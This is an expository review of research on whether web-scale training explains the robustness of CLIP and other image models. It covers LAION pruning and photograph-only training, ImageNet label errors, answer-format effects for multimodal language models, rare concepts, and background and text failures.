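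Similar images could matter more than duplicates. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified up to 69% of the sketches with duplicates, but only 35% of those with no close counterpart. This correlation doesn't prove that the similar images helped, because a clear, typical sketch is likely both to resemble other images on the web and to be easy to recognise. The group therefore retrained after discarding tens of millions of the images most similar to the sketches. This lowered accuracy on sketches much more than discarding the same number at random. On two sets of digits, which look nothing like ImageNet, it often lowered accuracy less than random removal did, so the discarded images were not simply the best in the collection.

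Cuts this large remove a great deal besides close matches. For the main experiment, the group wanted to remove only what made LAION closer to a test set than ImageNet is. For each test image t, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and used that similarity as a limit:

limit(t) = max over ImageNet images x of sim(t, x)

They then deleted every LAION image whose similarity to t exceeded the limit. Suppose a whippet sketch has a similarity of 0.60 to its closest ImageNet image, and of 0.90, 0.70 and 0.55 to three LAION images. They would delete the first two LAION images and keep the third. After they had done this for every sketch, no remaining LAION image was more similar to a sketch than that sketch's closest ImageNet image.

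The group worked with LAION-200M, a version of the collection without its many internal duplicates, which trains CLIP almost as well. They added ImageNet's training photographs, captioned "a photo of a" and the class name, so that both training sets had exactly the same limits. They then trained a small CLIP model from scratch on each version:

| Images removed | Number | ImageNet | Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet |
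|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% | 23.3% | 59.7% | 44.0% |
| Close to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% | 22.7% | 59.5% | 44.1% |
| Close to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% | 23.4% | 59.6% | 45.1% |
| Close to ObjectNet | 0.3 million | 68.8% | 50.1% | 72.8% | 22.7% | 59.4% | 43.7% |
| Close to any of the six sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% | 22.2% | 58.6% | 44.4% |

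Removing the training images close to ImageNet-Sketch lowered CLIP's accuracy on sketches by 5.4 points. An ordinary ImageNet network with the same ImageNet accuracy would score about 14% on sketches, so CLIP's lead fell from about 36 points to about 31. Close matches therefore account for roughly 15% of the lead. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that high similarity between training and test images could not be the main explanation, and that CLIP must be using the scale and diversity of its data to learn more general features.

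The first half of this conclusion is better supported than the second. The rule limits how close the nearest training image can be, but not how many images can come almost as close. After pruning, LAION still had 8.9 million images within 10% of the limit for some sketch, while ImageNet had 131,000. (The paper's text gives LAION 5 to 20 times as many such images across the test sets, but its table gives 68 times as many for sketches.) The group also pointed out that sketches of other animals and objects remained in the training set. They did not try to remove all sketches, because they had no reliable way to identify them and weren't sure whether to count a tattoo or a small drawing on a mug.

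### Removing every rendition

A year later, an overlapping group, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), built the missing classifier. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, they sorted 19,000 LAION images by hand into photographs, renditions and ambiguous cases. They counted an image as a photograph if it preserved fine surface texture and as a rendition if its surfaces were flat or simplified. They then trained classifiers on 13,000 of these images, with thresholds high enough that 98% of the images the classifiers accepted as photographs or renditions were correctly sorted.

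The classifiers extracted two datasets from LAION-200M, LAION-Natural with 57 million photographs and LAION-Rendition with 16 million renditions. They left out almost two-thirds of the collection as ambiguous. By this strict standard, at least 7.9% of LAION-200M consists of renditions, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet. The group also cleaned the test sets, some of which contained images of the wrong type. At a less strict setting, the classifiers labelled about a tenth of ImageNet-R, which is meant to contain only renditions, as photographs.

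The next table compares CLIP models, each trained on 57 million images. The scores are averages over the cleaned versions of five photographic test sets and seven sets of renditions. Most of the renditions come from DomainNet, which has about 345 classes in six styles, including paintings, clip art and quick doodles.

| Training images | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
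| 13 million photographs replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million photographs replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half. Accuracy on photographs did not fall, so LAION-Natural was not a worse dataset in general. The group did not control for possible differences between the objects in LAION-Natural and those in the random sample, but a serious shortage of some classes should have lowered accuracy on photographs too. The loss of the ambiguous images does not explain the result either, because adding back clear renditions was enough to restore the score.

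The group repeated the comparison with training sets of 4 to 57 million images. At every size, the photograph-only model was about 40% as accurate on most of the rendition sets as a model trained on the same number of random LAION images. More photographs did not narrow the gap in this range, though OpenAI's CLIP was trained on seven times as many images as the largest set.

### Photographs of unusual scenes

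According to the paper, training on web data "merely creates the illusion" of generalisation to new kinds of image. Its evidence supports this for renditions, since the photograph-only model's effective robustness on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch was much closer to that of ImageNet networks than to that of ordinary LAION models. On ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, however, the model's effective robustness was about the same as that of models trained on all of LAION. This confirms that drawings in the training data do not explain CLIP's lead on unusual photographs.

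Close copies don't explain web-trained models' accuracy on ObjectNet either. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found no near duplicates of ObjectNet's images in LAION, and LAION's images were hardly closer to ObjectNet's than ImageNet's were. Deleting the 266,000 LAION images that were closer changed accuracy only from 44.0% to 43.7%, well within the variation in their table.

CLIP's success on ObjectNet may still come from training on images with similar conditions. Web photographs presumably include many chairs lying on their sides and kettles on bedroom floors, and neither experiment removed them. The cosine similarity between CLIP vectors may also depend more on the object and the style of the picture than on the object's angle. Someone could train a classifier to find unusual poses and rooms, but Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the boundaries of such shifts to be harder to draw than the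 one between photographs and drawings. Nobody has yet run the kind of experiment on ObjectNet that badly weakened the case for generalisation to sketches.

### Mixing photographs and renditions

The group also combined the two datasets in different proportions while keeping the total size fixed. Overall accuracy was highest with a substantial share of both photographs and renditions, and the best ratio was similar at every size. The paper's text puts that ratio at between one and three photographs per rendition, but the graph's caption reverses this, so the exact figure is uncertain.

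In a second experiment, the group started with a fixed number of photographs and gradually added renditions. Models that started with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Training on photographs thus improves accuracy on renditions, but much less efficiently than training on renditions does. Adding renditions also slightly improved accuracy on photographs, but this benefit soon levelled off.

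### New combinations of style and object

The 2023 and 2024 results are compatible, although the 2024 paper is presented as a direct challenge to the earlier findings. When the group ran its new classifiers on the most heavily pruned training set from the 2023 experiment, it found at least 11 million renditions still there. Pruning had removed the drawings most like those in the test, but the model could still learn from millions of others how drawings represent things. A model trained on LAION-Natural did not have that opportunity. CLIP can therefore handle a particular sketch without having trained on a close match, as long as it has trained on other drawings. The later paper overturns only the suggestion that CLIP's features are general enough to manage without any drawings.

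This raises the question of whether a model that knows whippets from photographs and drawings from other subjects can put the two together. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, tested this with much smaller training sets. They added DomainNet images to a base of captioned photographs, controlling which styles and classes the model saw, and always tested it on sketches of the same classes:

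| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| No other styles | 19.5% |
| Four other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| Four other styles, and sketches of some other DomainNet classes | 28.1% |
| Four other styles, and sketches of classes outside DomainNet | 36.9% |
| Four other styles, and sketches that include the test classes | 44.3% |

Training on other styles alone closed about 43% of the gap between the first row and the last. Adding sketches of unrelated objects closed about 70% of it. A model can therefore generalise to a new combination of style and object, and to some extent to a new style, but it does better if it was trained on that combination.

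The third row is surprising because adding sketches to the training data slightly lowered accuracy. The sketched classes were among the possible answers in the test, and Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to associate sketches with those classes only. Their next result supports this, since accuracy rose when the training sketches showed only objects that were not possible answers.

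Kempf and colleagues suggest that this ability to combine a known style with a known object could explain why CLIP still performed so well after the 2023 pruning. This is plausible, but the pruning rule was not guaranteed to remove every sketch of a test class, so CLIP may have learned from some of those sketches directly. The ability also has limits. On DomainNet's doodles, a model with varied training recognised 50.7% of images from classes it had seen as doodles, but only 1.7% from classes it had not. Doodles shared fewer of the network's internal features with the other styles, which may be why knowledge of an object did not transfer.

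New combinations of objects seem to be easier. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested CLIP models on pictures whose objects had each appeared in the training data but never together. Given a caption, the models ranked the right picture in their top ten about as often for these new combinations as for familiar ones. Success depended on the geometric mean of the objects' frequencies. If one object appears in a million training images and another in 100, the mean is √(1,000,000 × 100), or 10,000, so a rare object lowers the success rate even when the other is common. The researchers counted an object as present only if the caption named it and an image-tagging model also found it, so some of the "new" combinations may have occurred in training images whose captions mentioned only one of the objects.

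Models can also fail on images similar to those in their training set. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, fine-tuned CLIP models on several kinds of image and tested them on another kind. A test image's similarity to its nearest neighbour in LAION-400M predicted accuracy only weakly. A much better predictor was how well CLIP had matched the image to the name of its class before fine-tuning. Accuracy was close to perfect where the match was good and could be almost zero where it was poor. Fine-tuning on other kinds of image did little to help if the model had not already learned to connect such images with the right word.

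### Six invented distortions

Instead of removing familiar images from the training set, Li and colleagues made test images that a web-trained model is unlikely to have met. Their LAION-C has five intensities for each distortion, like ImageNet-C, but replaces the familiar blur and noise with six stranger distortions:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the picture with a small photograph of similar average colour.
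- Glitched shifts random blocks sideways and separates the colour channels.
- Vertical lines redraws the picture as short, bent strokes.
- Geometric shapes covers it with 150 to 1,000 circles, squares, stars and other figures.
- Stickers covers it with 100 to 1,200 small patches from other photographs.
- Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid.

The group offers some evidence that LAION-C's distortions are rare on the web. On a standard measure of the distance between two sets of images, LAION-C was about 70 from LAION, while ImageNet-C was about 40 from it. The group also argues that LAION-C is harder for models, but a distortion can be hard without being new. Photographic mosaics and glitch art exist online, so some of the models were probably trained on a few milder examples of these distortions.

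The 58 models and 19 people sorted the images into 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and tool. Each person saw 600 images for 2.5 seconds each, had two seconds to answer, and earned a bonus for high accuracy. The next table gives averages over all five intensities. The best model is the highest scorer among the 18 for which the paper prints detailed results:

| Distortion | ResNet-50 | Best model | Best person | Average person |
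|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 28.0% | 53.6% | 58.0% | 50.8% |
| Glitched | 20.8% | 78.2% | 78.7% | 71.0% |
| Vertical lines | 18.8% | 58.2% | 55.3% | 43.6% |
| Geometric shapes | 21.2% | 81.0% | 40.4% | 34.3% |
| Stickers | 7.0% | 53.4% | 35.7% | 29.1% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 23.4% | 98.6% | 63.4% | 53.1% |

The best models beat the best person by a wide margin on shapes, stickers and the checkerboard. The other three results are too close to show whether the best model or the best person did better. Each person saw only two of the distortions, about 300 images of each, so an individual score has a margin of error of up to six points. At the highest intensity of vertical lines, people still did better than every model.

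EVA, a very large vision transformer, averaged 67.5% accuracy over LAION-C's six distortions, compared with 19.9% for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The gap is far smaller on clean ImageNet images, where EVA scores 89.8% and the ResNet-50 81.2%. Unless the distortions are much more common online than they seem, exposure to them in training cannot explain most of the gap on LAION-C. This is the best evidence in these experiments that large pretrained models can cope with conditions they have not seen.

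However, Li and colleagues suspect that the models get some answers from the background rather than by recognising the objects. At the highest intensity, the stickers and shapes hide more than 90% of the object, leaving only small parts of the background visible. People saw the same background but apparently made less use of it. The models and the people also made different mistakes. On a scale where 1 means errors on exactly the same images and 0 means no more overlap than chance, the agreement between models and people never rose much above 0.4.

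Some training methods also resemble the test. EVA learned partly by predicting hidden patches of images, which could have helped it recognise pictures covered in stickers. BEiT-v2 also learned this way, but its results only partly support this idea. Its larger version scored 43.8% on stickers, above the best person, but 11.8% on geometric shapes, far below the average person.

LAION-C's photographs come from ImageNet's validation set, and all 16 ordinary classifiers with detailed scores had been trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet. The distortions were new to them, but the objects, poses and backgrounds resembled those in their training images. The scores therefore don't measure how well CLIP would do without ImageNet's labels, or how well any of these models would handle images where both the distortion and the kind of scene are new.

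The results also don't show that web data caused the improvement. A mid-sized vision transformer trained only on images from the full ImageNet collection averaged 47.1%. One of similar size, pretrained on two billion LAION image-text pairs and then fine-tuned on ImageNet, averaged 36.4%. Its coarser image patches may have put it at a disadvantage, but it was trained on more than a hundred times as many different images. EVA, which scored highest of all, used only about 30 million images in its initial training.

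## Recognition errors that remain after web-scale training

Even on clean ImageNet photographs, the best models disagree with about a tenth of the validation labels. Some of these disagreements are model errors and others are labelling errors. In 2026 a group at the Czech Technical University in Prague relabelled the images to distinguish the two.

### Relabelling the validation images

Kisel, Volkov and colleagues relabelled 31,250 ImageNet validation images, 50 from each of 625 classes, for *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026). They left out most wild animals, which non-experts cannot identify reliably. ImageNet's original workers had only checked whether a picture showed one given class. The new annotators marked every listed class they found, using a model's 20 best guesses as a reminder. They found several listed classes in 38% of the images and none in 4%.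 In 9.5%, they found at least one listed class, but not the one on the original label.

The group then scored several models against both sets of labels. The models included GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL, which are multimodal language models that take images and text and answer in words, and EfficientNet-L2 and EVA-02, which learned from ImageNet's training labels.

| Model | Original labels | New labels |
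|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 68.7% | 76.7% |
| GPT-4o | 76.4% | 82.4% |
| SigLIP 2, largest version | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 88.2% | 88.9% |
| EVA-02 | 90.1% | 90.0% |

The correction cut EVA-02's lead over GPT-4o from 13.7 points to 7.7. EVA-02's own score hardly changed, because it lost credit for about 1,800 images where it had matched an original label that the annotators rejected, and gained credit for about as many where it was right only by the new labels. Where the annotators replaced the original label with other classes, EVA-02 had given the rejected answer about 60% of the time and GPT-4o about 38%. EVA-02 had probably learned some of ImageNet's mistakes from the training set, whose labels came from the same procedure.

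The new scoring is lenient because it accepts any class present in the image, and any answer if no listed class is present. The new labels also contain errors. The group rechecked images where the annotators had rejected the original label and GPT-4o's answer differed from the new label. In about half of these cases, annotators who saw GPT-4o's answer without knowing its source either adopted it or added it to their own.

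The original labels can be badly wrong, as an expert found when correcting four classes from the weasel family. Almost all the photographs labeled "black-footed ferret" show domestic ferrets, and more than half of the "weasel" labels are wrong. With the expert's labels, GPT-4o's accuracy on 159 images from these classes rose from 64% to 84%, and EVA-02's rose from 74% to 81%.

The same group extended the work to all 50,000 validation images in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel et al., 2026). They report that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, including the 3.8% of images that show no listed class. For example, the annotators traced a photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" to a biologist in Utah and found that it shows a sidewinder, a similar-looking American snake. A third of the images show several classes. This time the group excluded images without a listed class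 from the scores. GPT-5.4, a newer model, still rose from 72.5% to 77.6% with the corrected labels, so the lenient treatment of those images does not explain the earlier gains. EVA-02's score was again unchanged, at about 91%.

The new annotations also mark which objects are renditions. On images with a single class, renditions lowered accuracy by 2.3 points for GPT-5.4, 4.2 for SigLIP 2 and 9.8 for EfficientNetV2, another network trained on labels. This fits the earlier evidence that web-trained models handle renditions better, but there were only 410 such images, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

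Label errors affect the robustness tests too. Volkov and colleagues looked at images on which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2 gave the same answer, and counted how often that answer contradicted the label. The rate was 5.3% on relabelled ImageNet images of ObjectNet's classes and 9.0% on ObjectNet itself. They attribute the excess to wrong labels, and estimate that at least 436 of ObjectNet's 18,574 images and 2,861 of ImageNet-Sketch's 50,889 are mislabelled. Treating these figures as lower bounds assumes that the two models share mistakes no more often on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. Two models might easily make the same mistake about an upturned chair, so the true number could be lower. Even 436 errors would be little more than 2% of ObjectNet's images, far too few to explain the 40-point losses of earlier networks.

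### Answer format and the list of choices

An ImageNet classifier picks one of 1,000 classes, but a multimodal language model can write anything, so researchers have to decide how to ask the question and how to match the reply to a class. Kisel and colleagues show that these decisions can matter more than the choice of model.

The easiest format is multiple choice. The group gave GPT-4o one image from each of the 625 classes, together with the original label and a varying set of wrong answers:

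| Wrong answers offered | Accuracy on original labels |
|---|---|
| Three random classes | 99.6% |
| Three classes with similar names | 95.9% |
| Three classes that EVA-02 tends to confuse with the right one | 90.7% |
| All 999 other classes | 74.7% |

With random alternatives, GPT-4o could reject a volleyball and a geyser without knowing which breed of dog the picture showed. Choosing alternatives with similar names does not always make the test much harder. For "lens cap", this method offered "swimming cap", "bottle cap" and "shower cap", which look nothing like a lens cap. A score of 99.6% on such a test therefore does not show whether GPT-4o recognises objects better than EVA-02, which has to choose among all the classes.

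Long lists cause another problem, because models sometimes give an answer that is not on them. GPT-4o did this for 5% of the images and LLaVA-OneVision, an open model, for 27%. Earlier studies counted such answers as wrong. Kisel and colleagues instead used a text encoder to find the listed name closest in meaning, which raised LLaVA-OneVision's score from 43.4% to 52.7% and GPT-4o's from 75.4% to 76.4%. They used the same matching for an open-ended format, in which the model names the object without a list. LLaVA-OneVision did better this way, at 62.0%, but GPT-4o did worse, at 70.9%. (GPT-5.4's 72.5% comes from the open-ended format, so it should be compared with this figure and not with GPT-4o's 76.4%.)

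Small practical choices also had large effects. When LLaVA-OneVision had to reply with a class's number instead of its name, its accuracy fell from 42.6% to 7.7% on a sample of 625 images. Sending ten images in one request saves money, but when all ten came from the same class, GPT-4o tended to repeat its answer, and its score rose from 75.8% to 86.0%.

### Rare categories

Even with better labels and fairer questions, models still make errors, many of them on things that seldom appear in the training data. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, measured how CLIP's accuracy on a concept depends on the number of training images that show it.

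Udandarao and colleagues collected 4,029 concepts from 27 test sets. Most were class names, and the rest were nouns from captions and prompts. They then counted how often each concept appeared in the datasets used to train ten CLIP models, which ranged from 3 million to 400 million image–text pairs. A pair counted only if the concept appeared in both the caption and the image, a rule that Wiedemer and colleagues also used in later work. They compared these counts with the models' zero-shot accuracy on 17 classification datasets.

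For every architecture and training collection, average accuracy followed roughly

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(n)

where n is the number of matching pairs. Suppose a is 10 points and b is 15. A concept with 100 pairs then has an accuracy of 40%, one with 1,000 pairs has 55%, and one with 10,000 has 70%. The first 15-point gain takes 900 more pairs and the second takes 9,000. Accuracy grows by equal steps only if the data grow by equal multiples.

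Common concepts are also more likely to have training images that closely resemble the test images, which could produce the same pattern. Udandarao and colleagues therefore used Mayilvahanan and colleagues' pruning method to remove the 50 million LAION images most similar to the test sets. Accuracy fell considerably, but the relationship between accuracy and concept frequency remained. It also held for models trained on 30 million computer-generated image–text pairs.

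Collecting more web data is an inefficient remedy because more than two thirds of the concepts were extremely rare relative to the size of the collections. The same concepts also tended to be rare across collections, whose concept counts had correlations of 0.63 to 0.97, so switching to a different one would not help much.

To test rare concepts directly, the group downloaded about 130,000 images of the 290 least frequent ones, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird, and checked the labels by hand. On this "Let It Wag!" test, 40 CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet, although they had far fewer classes to choose from. The gap was smaller for stronger models. Among the larger models, each additional point on ImageNet corresponded to about 1.6 additional points on the rare concepts.

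Rarity may not fully explain the low scores. A wormsnake looks much like several other small brown snakes and might be hard to identify even with plenty of examples. The computer-generated collection weakens this objection somewhat, because its makers did not follow the web's distribution of concepts. But no one in this study changed a single concept's frequency and retrained the model, so the size of the effect for any particular class is uncertain. The straight line also describes averages over groups of concepts, which can hide large differences within a group.

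### Misleading backgrounds

CLIP can also fail to recognize common animals when they appear against unusual backgrounds. Wang, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, argued that the usual test sets cannot reveal this because researchers designed them around the weaknesses of ImageNet networks. Wang and colleagues designed their own test, CounterAnimal, to expose CLIP's weaknesses. It contains real photographs of 45 kinds of animal, all ImageNet classes, according to *SwordBench* (2026). One group of photographs shows the animals against common backgrounds, and the other shows them against plausible but less common ones, such as a polar bear on grass instead of snow.

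CLIP models with different image encoders and training collections all did clearly worse on the second group. The change of background affected networks trained on ImageNet much less, and they were sometimes more robust than the CLIP models. On natural shifts, CLIP models are usually the more robust. Larger CLIP models and better training data reduced the drop in performance.

Wang and colleagues also argue mathematically that the contrastive loss does not protect against such spurious associations. If most captions that mention polar bears accompany pictures of snow, training to match images with texts will pull the vector for snow towards the words "polar bear". Their argument may be compatible with the theory of Xue and colleagues, which predicts a benefit only from detailed captions.

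The way CounterAnimal's images were chosen biases the test against CLIP. According to the blog post *Spurious Features Robustness* (2025), the easy group consists of animals that CLIP models classified correctly, and the hard group consists of animals on which they were likely to fail. Some of CLIP's drop in accuracy on the hard group therefore comes from the selection itself. ImageNet-A has the opposite bias, because its makers filtered the images with a ResNet-50. Each test favors the kind of model that was not used to select its images, so CounterAnimal is poor evidence that ImageNet networks rely less on backgrounds than CLIP does. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026) notes that images that are hard for one family of image–text models are also hard for others. The failures are therefore not specific to one model, but models trained in similar ways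 on similar data would be expected to share them.

The background probably does not explain all of the loss. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports that a gap between the two groups remains even after the backgrounds are removed. The animals themselves must therefore differ between the groups, perhaps in pose, size or visibility, which would be expected if the selection favoured difficult pictures.

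*From What to How* (2025) instead searched inside CLIP for features that contributed more than expected to confident predictions, and found more than 220 failures of four kinds: misleading visual associations, words with two meanings such as "crane", compound names such as "Egyptian cat", and writing in the image. CLIP was less affected by the misleading associations than linear classifiers were, but much more affected by ambiguous names and writing. Larger versions did better on all of these. So CLIP does use backgrounds, but the evidence that it uses them more than other networks do is weak. Its trouble with words comes from learning from text, and ordinary classifiers do not share it.

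### Misleading words, fog and other changes

Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, tested how well models resist misleading text, using 1,000 photographs of objects with the wrong word attached, for example on a sticker. They compared ordinary CLIP models, SigLIP 2, and "robust" CLIP models that had received further adversarial training. The robust models were less accurate than ordinary CLIP, at 31.6% on the mislabelled objects and 34.2% on ImageNet-A. Training against one kind of change did not help with another, as Geirhos and colleagues had also found with different kinds of noise. SigLIP 2 did best on nearly every test.

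Jia and colleagues also generated pictures of ten kinds of animal from odd descriptions, such as green dogs in clothes stretching on a foggy day. A search program had evolved the descriptions over eight generations to cause as many errors as possible, so CLIP's score of only 38% on these pictures shows that such failures exist but doesn't measure how common they are.

A November 2026 test asks models to recognise an object from its shape alone. For *Semantic Apertures*, Vadaei, Shirian and Sabokrou (2026) took 600 ImageNet photographs and reduced each object to its outline and main inner edges. They then made it look as if someone had wiped that shape into a fogged mirror, with an unrelated scene visible through the gap. Top-1 accuracy among ImageNet's 1,000 classes was:

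| Model | Photograph | Shape on grey | Shape in fogged mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.0% | 32.2% | 1.6% |
| CLIP | 80.7% | 40.8% | 5.9% |
| DINOv2 | 92.8% | 55.4% | 6.1% |
| SigLIP 2 | 91.0% | 65.1% | 23.1% |

The models trained on larger collections kept more of their accuracy on the plain shapes, which agrees with their higher shape bias on the conflict images. All of them did badly on the mirrors. Low contrast seems to have caused most of the drop, because accuracy fell more when the researchers added fog with only plain grey behind it than when they added the unrelated scene. DINOv2's accuracy fell from 54.2% to 15.0% with the fog, and then to 6.5% with the scene.

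Newer multimodal language models scored much higher. On 498 of the mirror images, with ten classes to choose from, gemini-3.8-flash scored 79.3%, people 69.9% and gpt-6-luna 51.6%. Seven of the other networks, including CLIP, scored between 4% and 30% on almost the same images, where chance is 10%. Multimodal language models score below the best classifiers on ordinary ImageNet photographs, so their ranking there is a poor guide to their accuracy on strange images.

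How bad an image looks to a person is also a poor guide to how much a model's accuracy will fall. *VLM-RobustBench* tested nine open models on general questions about pictures. Severe darkening lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on average, but mild frosted-glass blur lowered it by 8.1. Turning the picture upside down did more harm than 39 of the 42 corruptions at full strength, although some questions may concern position, so turning the picture could change the right answer.

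Counting and visual search go beyond object recognition, and a model that names objects well may still be unable to do them. None of the models tested in *Blind-Spots-Bench* (Santelmo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) exceeded 60% on counting objects in images, though students had picked the questions because earlier models failed them. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, July 2026) tests models on tasks that require looking back at an image repeatedly, such as following one rope through a tangle. The best model tested solved 10.6% of the tasks, while three people averaged 96.1%.
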